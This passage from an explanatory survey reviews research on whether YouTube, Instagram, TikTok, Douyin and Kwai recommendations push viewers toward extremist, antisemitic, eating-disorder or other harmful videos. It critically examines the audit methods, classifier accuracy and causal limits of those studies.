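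What viewers would have watched without recommendations is the hardest part to test. Suppose Dev watches ten far-right videos in a month, all of them recommended. Without recommendations, he might have watched none, in which case the recommender caused all ten views, or he might have followed links from a forum to fifteen such videos, in which case it reduced his viewing. YouTube's log would record the same ten views in both cases.

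Researchers have used three main designs, each of which leaves something out.

| Design | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl with automated accounts | What YouTube recommends to an account that follows a fixed rule | What people would choose from those recommendations |
| Panel of real browsing | What people watched and how they got there | What they would have watched with other recommendations or none |
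| Comparison with a counterfactual (what would have happened otherwise) | How accounts with the same history diverge when some follow recommendations and one doesn't | Changes in belief |

### Commenters and crawls

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues used 72 million comments to look for users moving between channels. They sorted political channels into three communities. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consisted of academics and podcast hosts who discussed subjects such as race and IQ. The "Alt-lite" denied being white supremacist but entertained the same ideas, and the "Alt-right" openly supported them.

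They then followed people who in 2017 had commented only on videos from the two milder communities. By 2018, more than 60,000 of them, about 12% of those who could still be tracked, had commented on an Alt-right video, compared with about 5% of people who had commented only on large media channels. Roughly 40% of the people commenting on Alt-right videos in 2018 had previously commented only on videos from the milder communities.

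This is good evidence that many people moved towards more extreme channels, but it doesn't show why. They might have followed a recommendation, a link from another site or a guest they had seen interviewed. The researchers also chose people who had not yet commented on the Alt-right, so they could only stay where they were or move towards it. The comparison with media channels partly corrects for this, but the study didn't count people who moved away from the Alt-right.

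To study the recommendations themselves, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected more than two million in mid-2019 and simulated a viewer clicking on them at random. Starting from an Alt-lite channel and taking five steps, the simulated viewer reached an Alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts through YouTube's lists of related channels, and about once in 2,000 through recommended videos, which are what most viewers see. Even the second figure is too high, because the simulation ignored recommendations to channels outside the study, which made up over three-quarters of the total. But the recommendations weren't personalised, and a real viewer with a history of Alt-lite videos might have seen quite different ones.

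Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, dealt with this by giving 100,000 automated accounts a history. An earlier version of the work, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), describes the method. Each account watched 100 random videos of one political slant, for 30 seconds each. It then recorded its homepage and followed a trail of "Up Next" recommendations. The researchers worked out each video's slant from the people who had shared it on Twitter:

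slant = (C − L) / (C + L)

C is the number of well-known conservative accounts that these people followed, and L is the number of liberal ones. If they followed 90 conservative accounts and 30 liberal ones, the slant is 60/120, or 0.5, which the study counted as centre-right.

YouTube recommended videos that matched each account's politics, and for right-leaning accounts the match became closer deeper into the recommendation trail. The recommendations did not become meaningfully more extreme in slant, but a growing proportion came from extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels, especially for right-leaning accounts. These findings can both be true because slant depends on who shares a video, not on what it claims, so a video about secret weather control that both sides share would score near zero. In 2022 the team had described the recommendations as "increasingly radical",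 so the published conclusion is narrower than the one many people remember.

These accounts watched only political videos from one side and then followed every recommendation, which hardly anyone does. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube and problematic content, concluded that the recommender "can facilitate pathways" to such videos. That seems a fair reading of the crawls, which show that recommendations can lead to these videos but don't measure how many people follow them there.

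### What real viewers did

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) studied the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. News of any kind made up only 11% of what they watched on YouTube. Far-right channels' share of all viewing time rose from 0.17% to 0.30% over the period, although the number of people who mainly watched them did not grow. The share for "anti-woke" channels, which define themselves by opposing progressive social movements, rose from 0.31% to 1.02%.

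The researchers checked which page each person had open just before a video.

| Previous page | Far-right videos | Left-leaning videos |
|---|---|---|
| Site outside YouTube | 41% | 34% |
| Another YouTube video | 36% | 40% |
| YouTube homepage | 8% | 11% |
| Channel page | 7% | 3% |
| Search | 6% | 10% |
| Other | 2% | 2% |

Recommendations appear next to other videos and on the homepage, so they probably account for no more than about 44% of far-right views, compared with 51% of left-leaning ones. (People with several tabs open blur these figures a little.)

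If recommendations led viewers to far-right videos, those videos should also become more common late in a long session. In sessions of at least 20 videos they didn't, and if anything they were slightly more common near the start. This is evidence against a rapid shift within a single session, but it would miss a gradual shift over weeks caused by homepage recommendations.

About 2% of the people who mainly watched anti-woke channels in one month mainly watched far-right channels the next, while about 6% of the far-right group moved the other way. Because the anti-woke group was larger for much of the period, the number of people moving in each direction may have been closer than these percentages suggest.

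Far-right viewers on YouTube were also three times as likely as the average user to visit far-right websites. Hosseinmardi and colleagues take this as a sign that viewing reflects people's existing tastes, but it would also fit people acquiring the taste on YouTube and then looking for more elsewhere.

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension that also recorded the recommendations people ignored, which a browsing panel doesn't. In the second half of 2020, 1,181 Americans installed it. The researchers compiled separate lists of "alternative" channels, such as those of Joe Rogan and Steven Crowder, and extremist channels, such as that of the former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke. They found that 15% of participants watched at least one alternative video and 6% at least one extremist video. Just 0.6% of participants,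 about seven people in a sample of this size, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels.

People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of the views of extremist videos, and people who subscribed to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93% of the views of alternative videos. About half the people who watched an extremist video, and more than half of those who watched an alternative one, subscribed to no channel of that type, but on average they spent 12 seconds a week or less on such videos. Many participants had answered questions in 2018 about their attitudes to women and Black Americans. The researchers' model predicted that people with the lowest score for hostility to women would watch 0.4 minutes of alternative videos a week, and people with the highest score 383 minutes. The viewing was measured in 2020, so it can't have caused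 those answers, although videos that people watched before the survey might have.

Chen and colleagues then counted rabbit holes directly. They applied four conditions one after another, so the cases in each row of the table also meet the conditions in the rows above.

| Condition | Share of all video views | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
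| That channel was of a more extreme type than the one they were watching | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| They didn't subscribe to it | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| They didn't subscribe to any channel of its type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

One view in 10,000 is a very small share, though 3% of American adults would be several million people. The last condition is also strict. If YouTube had led someone to an extremist channel in 2018 and they had subscribed, they would have counted as an existing fan in the 2020 study. Chen and colleagues accept that the people most at risk may already have been radicalised before the recording began.

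### Counterfactual bots

None of these studies compares a viewer with the same viewer under different conditions. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used automated accounts to make that comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They started with the desktop viewing of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022 and chose 125 "focal users", taking 120 consecutive videos from each one's history. Of these users, 32 watched mostly centrist news and 93 watched far-right news in low, medium or high amounts. Such viewers made up only about 1% of the histories, so a random sample would have contained too few of them.

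For each focal user, four logged-in accounts watched the first 60 videos in the same order, for lengths of time based on how long the real person had watched. At this point YouTube had the same information about all four. The accounts then split up for another 60 videos:

| Account | How it chose the next 60 videos |
|---|---|
| Control | Watched what the real person had watched next |
| Up next | Always took the top video in the sidebar |
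| Random sidebar | Picked at random from the top 30 in the sidebar |
| Random homepage | Picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage |

Two accounts with identical histories still get slightly different recommendations, so the researchers repeated the procedure two or three times for most users. They gave each video its channel's partisan score, which averages zero across channels and has a standard deviation of 0.08. Anything above 0.16 counted as far right. The quantity of interest was:

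preference = score of the control's video − score of the recommended video

This number was positive for all three rules, so the accounts that followed the recommender scored lower than the control. It would have been negative if the recommender had pushed people to the right. The gap was small for people with centrist histories and grew with the amount of far-right material in the first 60 videos. According to the study's regression, someone with 20 far-right and 20 centrist videos in that history would go on to watch videos scoring about 0.07 higher than those the "Up Next" account watched, a difference of nearly one standard deviation. That figure is an average, and individual gaps varied widely around it, since the regression explained only about 5% of the variation.

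The result held when the researchers copied far-left viewers, when the accounts of the heaviest far-right viewers subscribed to their favourite channels, and after a burst of far-right videos. In the earlier panel, people who watched such a burst later watched more far-right videos. In the new experiment, the gap between real viewers and the recommender widened after a burst. This suggests that the bursts reflected a change in what people wanted, rather than setting off a run of extreme recommendations.

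However, the real person had been choosing from YouTube's suggestions all along, so the control does not show what they would have watched without recommendations. Suppose two of every 20 recommended videos are far-right, and a viewer always picks one of those two. All of this person's far-right viewing comes from recommendations, yet an account that picks at random will choose a far-right video only 10% of the time. In the experiment, the whole difference would count as preference. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the claim that recommendations push passive viewers towards extreme videos, but much weaker evidence against the claim that they keep supplying such videos to viewers who want them.

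A second experiment tested how quickly recommendations change when an account switches from far-right to centrist viewing. Accounts copied the viewing of 44 people who watched medium or high amounts of far-right video, then switched to a centrist's history. After 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and about 30 from the centrist's, the sidebar looked the same as a centrist's. The homepage became neutral on average at about the same point, but a few far-right videos were still appearing after 90. When the accounts had first copied 120 videos instead of 30, the homepage took longer to change, but the sidebar didn't.

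The sidebar may adapt quickly partly because it responds to the video that is playing. The homepage is probably the bigger problem for someone trying to give up far-right videos, since they see it each time they open the site. Past viewing also loses its influence on recommendations only as the person watches other videos, and thirty videos might take a heavy user a day and a light user a month.

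### The amplification paradox

Researchers who crawl recommendations find that following them leads to more problematic channels, while researchers who study real viewers find that recommendations matter little. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, show that one simple recommender can produce both results.

Their simulation has 600 users and 600 videos, of which 75 are far-left and 75 far-right. The recommender uses collaborative filtering, much like the table that predicted Dev's rating of the jazz concert, and offers 20 videos at a time. Each video has a fixed value to each user, and the most extreme videos have a high value to a few users and a very low value to everyone else.

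When simulated users clicked at random, as the automated accounts in a crawl do, they saw extreme videos more and more often, wherever they started. For those who started with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. When simulated users chose the videos they valued more, they picked extreme videos less often than they would have with no recommender.

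An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a catalogue has 75 far-right videos and 525 others, and a centrist values each far-right video at 1 and each of the others at 10. If the centrist chose from the whole catalogue, with chances proportional to value, far-right videos would make up 75/(75 + 5,250), or 1.4%, of their choices. Now suppose the recommender offers a list of 20 videos, three of them far-right. Someone clicking at random would pick a far-right video 15% of the time, but the centrist would do so 3/(3 + 170), or 1.7%, of the time. Because the centrist usually skips these videos, the recommender learns to offer fewer. When the list has only one, the centrist picks it 0.5% of the time, which is below the 1.4% for the whole catalogue.

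Nothing in the model depends on politics, so the same thing would happen with any subject that a few people love and most don't care about. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of Japanese carpentry. They present the model as a possible explanation and didn't try many settings. The model also assumes that tastes never change. If watching a far-right video made the next one more appealing, as in the simulations of preference shifts, the values would change and the recommender might stop holding extreme videos back.

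### Supply and demand

The political scientists Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips proposed that supply and demand explain why extreme channels found an audience on YouTube. As Horta Ribeiro and colleagues summarise their account, these videos do well because some people want them, and YouTube makes it easy to reach a small, scattered audience and earn money from it. On this view, a white nationalist channel would still find viewers through subscriptions and links if YouTube switched its recommendations off. The findings on subscribers and outside links fit this account well.

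The account leaves open whether creators follow their audience's demands or lead them. Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) investigated this question in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*. They surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later, asking how far they would support illegal or violent action for their side on issues such as abortion and vaccines. They then compared the viewing of 52 people whose answers had become much more extreme with that of 286 whose answers had changed little.

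The 52 viewers watched videos with 7% more angry language and 13% more language of grievance. Yet the anger in what they watched fell by roughly 30% over the year, which doesn't fit steady escalation. The channels they watched most heavily were mostly news channels from across the political spectrum, including Fox News, CNN and MSNBC.

Chandio and Nithyanand tested whether supply helped to predict demand a few days later, and whether demand helped to predict supply. When these channels published angrier videos, the 52 then watched angrier videos, and the reverse was also true. For language about power and about rival groups, only supply predicted demand. This suggests that creators partly shape demand. But a major news event such as the invasion of Ukraine affects both what channels publish and what people watch. The researchers also reported the time lag that gave the strongest result for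 each test, which makes chance findings more likely. The study didn't record recommendations, so it can't show whether the recommender helped the angrier videos to spread.

### Where the YouTube evidence is thin

All the recommendations in these studies date from after YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019. The comments and the first browsing panel go back further, but they don't record what YouTube recommended. The recommender may have been much worse in 2016, and nobody outside the company can rerun the old version to check.

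An average can also hide a large effect on a small group. Suppose a recommender adds 100 minutes a week of extremist viewing for five people in 1,000 and takes away one minute for each of the other 995. Average viewing falls by about half a minute, even though five people now have a serious problem. About seven people did most of the extremist viewing in Chen and colleagues' sample, so even a large effect on a few individuals would be hard to detect.

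The panels and the counterfactual bots both relied on desktop browsing. In Hosseinmardi and colleagues' first study, about 40% of people on a phone panel visited YouTube in a given month, compared with 20% on the desktop panel. People also watch Shorts mostly on phones, and because Shorts start automatically, viewers have less chance to decline a recommendation.

*Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal, 2025) tested how Shorts responds to viewing time alone. A program scrolled through chains of 50 Shorts on Russia and China. It either watched every video for three seconds or stayed for up to a minute when the title looked relevant. Staying longer roughly doubled the average relevance of later videos on Russia in general, from about 0.16 to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 2, but made little difference for videos on the South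 China Sea dispute. Shorts therefore reacts to viewing time, but even the simulated viewer who lingered on relevant videos saw mostly unrelated ones. Neither this study nor the TikTok audit of gaming and food accounts described earlier examined extremism, though the audit does show how fast TikTok's feed adapts to a hobby.

YouTube's system has also changed since these experiments, and language models now supply some of its candidate videos. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* tested three language models by having them reorder YouTube's sidebar recommendations to match a person's recent viewing. Two of the three moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up the list for people who had watched such videos before. YouTube doesn't use these models this way, but the result suggests that the moderating effect found in early 2023 may not last if personalisation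 improves.

### Instagram in 2026 and the single test account

In November 2026 the Nexus Project, an antisemitism research group, published *A Guide To Antisemitism On The New Instagram*. Its researchers opened a new account, followed only Instagram's own account, searched for "synagogue" and watched a few of the suggested videos. The first video was an AI-generated scene of Jews worshipping the Antichrist. In less than an hour, nearly the whole feed was antisemitic.

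Harrison Dupré (2026), a reporter, then tried something similar in *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account*. Searches for terms such as "rabbi" and "Judaism" brought up travel videos alongside hateful memes. Antisemitic conspiracy theories reached the home feed within 20 minutes and filled it within an hour, followed by racist and misogynist videos. Harrison Dupré didn't like or follow anything, but tapped on some hateful posts and scrolled through the accounts that had shared them. Instagram would have recorded this as interest, so the searches alone may not have produced the feed.

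Meta replied that opening an account to engage with particular content "is not representative of any genuine, legitimate use case". This objection is partly fair, since most people don't look through one hateful account after another. But searching for "synagogue" is ordinary, and a curious or shocked teenager might well tap on what comes up.

In a test with one account, Instagram's recommender built an overwhelmingly antisemitic feed from a neutral search and some browsing, and none of Meta's safeguards prevented it. This shows that it can happen but gives very little evidence of how often it does. If it happened to only 5% of such accounts, a single test would still find it one time in 20. If the true rate were about 22%, two independent tests would both find it one time in 20. These calculations also assume that someone would have published a test that found nothing, which is doubtful.

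A test with one account also can't identify the cause. Doing so would take many accounts, some tapping on the hateful posts, others skipping them, and another group searching for "cathedral" or "mosque". Nexus Project blames Meta's looser moderation since January 2025, which is plausible, but there is no 2024 run of the same test to compare the feed with. Meta told Harrison Dupré (2026), for *Instagram's Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds*, that the prevalence of hateful conduct on its platforms had stayed the same since 2025. That measure counts violations of Meta's rules, and when Nexus Project reported videos, Meta replied that they didn't break any.

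Two other reports that year came from the Combat Antisemitism Movement, a campaign group. One found that Instagram showed conspiracy theories and Nazi propaganda to users who had engaged with self-improvement videos, according to Israel National News' *New report* (2026). For the other, the group sampled 1,960 videos from accounts that post short clips and judged 92 of them (4.7%) antisemitic. Lempkowicz (2026), in *Antisemitic content nearly seven times more likely to go viral*, reports that these were heavily over-represented among the accounts' most-viewed videos. The views could have come from recommendations, followers or people sending the clips to each other.

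## What recommendations show to children and people in distress

A video that most people can watch safely may harm someone who is ill, grieving or very young. YouTube's *An updated approach to eating disorder-related content* says that a creator's account of recovering from an eating disorder can make some viewers feel less alone but may be triggering for others. In comments to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, the Australian charity Butterfly said that human reviewers struggle to tell recovery videos from ones that promote the illness. The classifiers that demote borderline videos also give each video one score for all viewers, even though the same video can affect them differently.

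Watch time doesn't distinguish these viewers either. Suppose two people watch the same eight-minute recovery video to the end. One finds it encouraging, while the other is ill and compares her body with the creator's throughout. The log is identical, so a ranker trained on it will recommend similar videos to both. Surveys might not help much. One 18-year-old told CBS News that YouTube had kept her believing her anorexia wasn't a problem, because so many people online were doing the same thing. She might have given those videos high ratings at the time.

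### A search for help on TikTok

*Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026) tested whether TikTok treats a person looking for help differently from one expressing distress. The study ran 30 new US accounts for the first week of January 2026. On the first day, half searched for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely" and half for phrases such as "depression help". Each half then split into three groups of five with different viewing rules.

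All the accounts scrolled through about 40 videos a day in the For You feed, 8,727 in total. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, classified each video by whether it concerned mental health. One group of accounts watched mental health videos for 25 seconds longer than other videos. A second group skipped mental health videos and lingered on the others, and a third watched every video for six to eight seconds. No account liked or followed anything.

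The table shows the average share of videos that the model classed as mental-health content.

| First search | Watched them longer | Watched everything briefly | Skipped them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed distress | 45% | 20% | 13% |
| Asked for help | 45% | 16% | 11% |

The accounts' viewing behavior mattered far more than what they had typed. All six groups began at similar levels. The share dropped on the second day for accounts that skipped mental-health videos or watched passively, but kept rising for several days for accounts that lingered on them.

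The search did affect the mix of videos. Among accounts that lingered, those that had searched for help received more supportive than harmful videos, while those that had expressed distress received more harmful than supportive ones. But potentially harmful videos appeared in every group. Most were milder, such as "good vibes only" messages that dismiss illness, or misleading checklists for self-diagnosis. Videos in the suicide and self-harm category were somewhat less common.

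The labels are only moderately accurate. One person checked 100 of the videos. The model had found every mental-health video among them (a recall of 100%), but only 63% of those it flagged really were about mental health (its precision). Jamie and colleagues combine the two into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 77% for mental-health content. The scores were lower for harmful videos (65%) and supportive ones (64%).

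Errors like these matter most where the measured share is low. The model flagged about a quarter of all the videos in the study. If 37% of those flags were wrong, it must have wrongly flagged about 11% of the unrelated videos. An account with no mental-health videos in its feed would then appear to have 11%, which is about what the skipping accounts had. Correcting for these false flags lowers the lingering accounts' share from 45% to about 39%, so the effect of lingering is real. The evidence that one search has a lasting effect is much weaker, especially because the audit had no search-free accounts for comparison.

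A similar problem affects the finding that at least 98.5% of sessions contained a potentially harmful video within the first 40. If a model wrongly flagged one harmless video in ten, 98.5% of sessions with 40 harmless videos (1 − 0.9⁴⁰) would contain at least one flagged video.

The meaning of the two searches is also in some doubt. A person who types "I feel depressed and lonely" may well be hoping for help, so TikTok could have good reason to treat the searches alike. The better criticism is that TikTok gave neither group much protection.

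### Three European countries and a broad definition of harm

In a larger audit, *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) looked at many kinds of harmful video. They set up three accounts for each combination of country (France, Italy or Sweden) and stated age (13, 16, 19 or 40), and collected 36,971 videos in two periods. Around New Year 2026, the accounts only scrolled. In April, they scrolled, searched for terms linked to harmful content, then scrolled again.

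Nobody could label that many videos by hand, so the researchers compared four language models with human judgements on a sample of 300. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of videos on which two labellers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two native speakers in each country agreed on 80.3% of the videos. They would have agreed on about 57% by chance, so their kappa was 0.54. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.42 against the labels each pair settled on together.

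That model missed 48 of the 100 videos that people judged harmful and wrongly flagged 24 of the other 190. Unlike the model in the mental-health audit, which overcounted harmful videos, it therefore tended to undercount them. Saffari and Pierri used it to label about 5,200 videos from the full collection. The table shows the share it labeled harmful for two of the four ages.

| Country and stated age | Feed, New Year | Feed, April, before searching | Search results, April |
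|---|---|---|---|
| France, 13 | 25% | 10% | 42% |
| France, 19 | 23% | 7% | 50% |
| Italy, 13 | 28% | 44% | 43% |
| Italy, 19 | 49% | 7% | 50% |
| Sweden, 13 | 24% | 13% | 37% |
| Sweden, 19 | 38% | 23% | 35% |

In all twelve combinations, between 35% and 56% of the videos returned by search were harmful. In ten of them, this was clearly a higher share than in the feed just before. High rates are to be expected when someone searches for harmful material, but the accounts saw no warning or block, even at a stated age of 13. After the searches, the share of harmful videos in the feed returned to roughly its earlier level. This fits the finding that TikTok's feed responds mainly to what people watch, since the accounts had moved on from each video within about a second.

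Saffari and Pierri emphasise that Italy had the highest rate at every age in the New Year period, but by April the rate for Italian 19-year-olds had fallen from 49% to 7%, while the rate for Italian 13-year-olds had risen. A sevenfold change in one group's rate within three months makes the difference between countries hard to interpret.

The rates also depend on the definition of harm, which has 13 categories, including gambling, alcohol and sexually suggestive content. At least one of two versions of the model flagged about 1,600 videos. Sexually suggestive videos made up 39% of these, disordered eating 11%, and suicide and self-harm under 2%. Without the sexually suggestive category, Italy's overall New Year rate would fall from 39% to about 15%. TikTok allows some of this material for adults, so a recommendation that fails to protect a 13-year-old may be ordinary for a 40-year-old.

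Evidence on whether TikTok protects younger accounts is mixed. Adult-only categories became more common with age in the Italian and Swedish feeds, as they should if age limits work. But material that TikTok bans for everyone was no rarer for minors, and in search results, 13-year-olds got about as much adult-only content as adults did. Of two earlier audits that Saffari and Pierri cite, one found little difference between minors and adults, and the other found that 13-year-olds encountered harmful videos more often than 18-year-olds.

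### Douyin and Kwai before and after a crackdown

In *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a different definition, covering videos that feature or target adolescents and could foreseeably harm them. They posed as teenagers on Kwai and Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart. Their classifier flagged 6.11% of the 168,165 recommended videos they collected in July, October and December 2025. More than half of the flagged videos were sexualised videos of minors, a category that included suggestive dancing. Another 17% showed life-threatening stunts, and 4% showed self-injury or extreme body modification.

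The classifier was about 94% accurate on a test set in which half the videos were harmful, and it wrongly flagged 3.43% of the harmless ones. Harmful videos are much rarer in a real feed, so at that error rate, more than half of the 6.11% of videos flagged there would be mistakes. The true error rate in the feed must have been lower, since the share flagged for one account later fell to 2.90%. Still, the 96% precision measured on the test set can't be applied to the feed.

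On average, the flagged videos had half as many likes as harmless videos on Douyin and 89% as many on Kwai. A ranker that relied on likes would therefore tend to rank them lower, but Zhou and colleagues didn't measure watch time, and people may watch a dangerous stunt to the end without giving it a like.

Uploaders also tried to get past the platforms' filters. In a sample of 1,755 harmful videos that people had checked, 11% disguised the subject with jokes or euphemisms, and 23% added irrelevant text or effects that could distract a classifier. Most videos that the researchers' classifier flagged stayed up. After a month, 96% of those from December were still available on Kwai and 83% on Douyin, though some may have been harmless videos flagged by mistake.

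In September 2025 the Chinese government began a nationwide crackdown on content harmful to minors. Zhou and colleagues followed two accounts before and after it.

| Account | July | October | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, no history | 14.6% | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| Had liked and followed ordinary content | 12.9% | 3.1% | 3.9% |

Each July and October figure is based on thousands of videos, so the fall is too large to be sampling error. It is good evidence that something changed, and the crackdown is the obvious candidate. But the study used two accounts and had no comparison group, so other causes are possible, such as the school holidays in July.

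A user's behaviour could still push the rate of harmful videos up afterwards. In October, such videos made up 4% of another account's feed. In December, the account opened the comments on more than 50 harmful videos without liking or posting anything. The share rose to 51% the next day and fell to 12–13% within a week. The recommender might respond in the same way to a teenager who opened those comments out of alarm. Changing an account's stated age or sex made almost no difference.

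Both apps have an optional Youth Mode, which showed none of the flagged material in 8,551 videos. In the researchers' survey of 683 Chinese adolescents, only 42% of those aged 12–13 and 31% of those aged 16–17 used it. Many of the others thought it unnecessary or dull. *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features*, by Ma, Geissler and colleagues (2026), found that the Western platforms YouTube, TikTok, Meta and Snapchat described many protective features in 352 press releases and safety articles but gave little evidence that the features worked.

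### Eating-disorder videos on YouTube

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, has twice tested YouTube's recommendations on eating disorders. For *YouTube's Anorexia Algorithm* (2024), its researchers used the account of a fictional 13-year-old American girl. They opened an eating-disorder video, recorded the top ten "Up Next" recommendations, cleared the history and repeated this 100 times. They judged 344 of the 1,000 recommendations to be harmful eating-disorder content that broke YouTube's rules. Another 294 concerned weight loss or other aspects of eating disorders, and 50 of the 1,000 involved self-harm or suicide.

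Every test began with a video about eating disorders, so the one-in-three figure measures what YouTube recommends to someone who has just found such a video, not what it recommends to an ordinary teenager. A different suggestion might do the most good at that moment. CCDH also reported 100 harmful videos to YouTube, which took no action on 81 of them. A version of the study for the EU, CCDH (2025), examined what YouTube recommended to 13-year-olds there.

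By July 2026 the share of harmful recommendations had fallen to one in nine, according to MLex's *YouTube has fewer eating disorder recommendations after regulation, group says* (2026). Gutelle's *YouTube has limited eating disorder videos, but there’s more work to do* (2026) adds that YouTube now shows crisis support links for several search terms associated with eating disorders.

In the British part of CCDH's test, researchers watched ten videos about dieting and body image, then classified the next 100 recommendations. One in ten was harmful, down from one in four in 2024, before Britain's new duties to protect children came into force. CCDH credits regulation for the improvement, but Citinewsroom's *YouTube still recommending eating disorder videos to teens, research finds* (2026), which republishes a BBC report, says American and EU accounts gave similar results. The United States has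 no equivalent law, so YouTube probably changed its system everywhere. Foreign regulation may have prompted that change, but the test can't show whether it did.

None of the harmful videos recommended in the British test carried a panel linking to crisis support, although some harmless videos about dieting did. If the platform uses the same classifier to demote videos and to add panels, a harmful video that the classifier misses would be neither demoted nor given a panel.

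YouTube replied that it had removed the videos in the report. It said it bans content that encourages or teaches eating disorders, and that it wants people to be able to share stories of recovery. Removing the videos doesn't address the finding about recommendations, because the system had suggested them before anyone outside the company complained.

### Ordinary family videos

Some of the harm is to children who appear in the videos, rather than to viewers. In June 2019 the New York Times reported on work by Jonas Kaiser, Yasodara Córdova and Adrian Rauchfleisch, who had followed YouTube's recommendations from sexual content. The recommendations led to videos of younger and younger people, and eventually to ordinary home videos of children, which families had uploaded for friends and relatives. Some of these had hundreds of thousands of views.

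Nobody at YouTube had programmed the system to do this. Collaborative filtering links videos that the same people watch, whatever their subject. If people with a sexual interest in children watch innocent clips from many unrelated families, it links those clips and recommends the rest to the next person who watches a few.

A classifier that checks videos one at a time would flag nothing, because the harm comes from how the videos are grouped and who is watching. Ma and colleagues call the inappropriate spread of children's videos "circulation risk" and added it to an established list of online dangers to children. The researchers had no access to viewing logs, so they could show where the recommendations led but not how many people followed them.

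Earlier that year, YouTube had turned off comments on many videos of children after complaints about predatory remarks. It responded to the new findings by limiting recommendations of videos that it judged to put children at risk. It declined to stop recommending all videos of children, saying that many creators depend on that traffic. The narrower limit spares family channels and children's entertainers, but it requires YouTube to recognise risk in videos that look harmless. YouTube's newer semantic IDs also learn from shared audiences, so a similar group could form again unless other safeguards prevent it.

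### From exposure to injury

The audits record which videos automated accounts were shown, so they can't measure harm to people. Many people who see a harmful video are not harmed by it. Showing that a recommendation harmed someone requires evidence that a real person saw the video, that it left them worse off, and that they would not have found something similar without the recommendation.

The clearest causal evidence comes from experiments that assign people to watch different videos. In a 2024 study in *PLOS ONE*, Blackburn and Hogg showed 273 women aged 18–28 either TikTok videos that promoted anorexia or neutral ones. Body satisfaction fell in both groups, but it fell more among those who saw the anorexia videos, who also became more accepting of society's beauty standards. The study shows an immediate effect on attitudes, but not that the effect lasts or leads to illness, and it included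 no children.

The best studies of self-harm content follow people over time. Arendt, Scherr and Romer (2019) surveyed 729 young American adults twice, a month apart. Those who had seen self-harm on Instagram were more likely to report self-harm and suicidal thoughts in the second survey, even after the researchers adjusted for several known risk factors. But people who are already getting worse may see more of this material because they look for it or linger on it, and the adjustments may not fully account for that.

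Research on social media as a whole has limited relevance here, because it can measure harms that recommendations didn't cause. A 2022 study by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin found that American college students' mental health declined slightly after Facebook reached their campus between 2004 and 2006. This is unusually good causal evidence because Facebook reached different colleges at different times. However, Facebook had no algorithmic feed then, so something other than recommendations must have caused the decline.

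As with extremist viewing, averages can hide harm to the people most at risk. If recommendations seriously harmed one teenager in 10,000, an experiment with a few hundred people would almost certainly include none of those harmed. Researchers can't ethically solve this by showing harmful videos to children who are already ill.

Surveys suggest that reactions vary widely. In a survey by Zhou and colleagues, about two-thirds of adolescents said harmful videos had little influence on them, and the rest reported strong effects on their emotions and values. *Social Media, Eating Disorders, and Self-Harm Risk* (2026) reports a survey by NEDA, an American charity, of nearly 2,700 carers, professionals and people with experience of eating disorders. Respondents who felt triggered had spent about as much time online as the others. This fits the idea that content matters more than time spent online,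 but respondents chose to take part and judged the effects themselves.

Molly Russell, a British girl, died in 2017 aged 14 after seeing large amounts of material about depression, self-harm and suicide online. In 2022 a coroner concluded that this content had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". The coroner relied on a detailed record of what she had seen, which audits with automated accounts don't have. An individual case like this can therefore establish more about one person, but it can't show how often such deaths occur.

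It is therefore reasonable to think that recommendations harm some vulnerable people, and the short-term effect on body image is well supported. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many people they harm, or how much a safer recommender would reduce that number.

### Courts and regulators

Lawmakers and juries have acted without that estimate. In the main American case, a young woman said she had become addicted to Meta's and YouTube's platforms as a child. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported that a Los Angeles jury found on 25 March 2026 that the companies had harmed her, a day after a New Mexico jury found against Meta. *Measuring Risk 2* (2026), by KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, says the Los Angeles jury found the companies negligent in designing their platforms.

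The focus on design matters because Section 230, a 1996 US law, shields platforms from many claims over what their users post. An argument about features such as endless scrolling can avoid that shield more easily than one about particular videos. Because the case focused on design, the verdict doesn't settle whether a platform is liable for recommending a harmful video. A civil jury decides whether a product probably harmed one person, so the verdict is not an estimate of the effect on teenagers in general.

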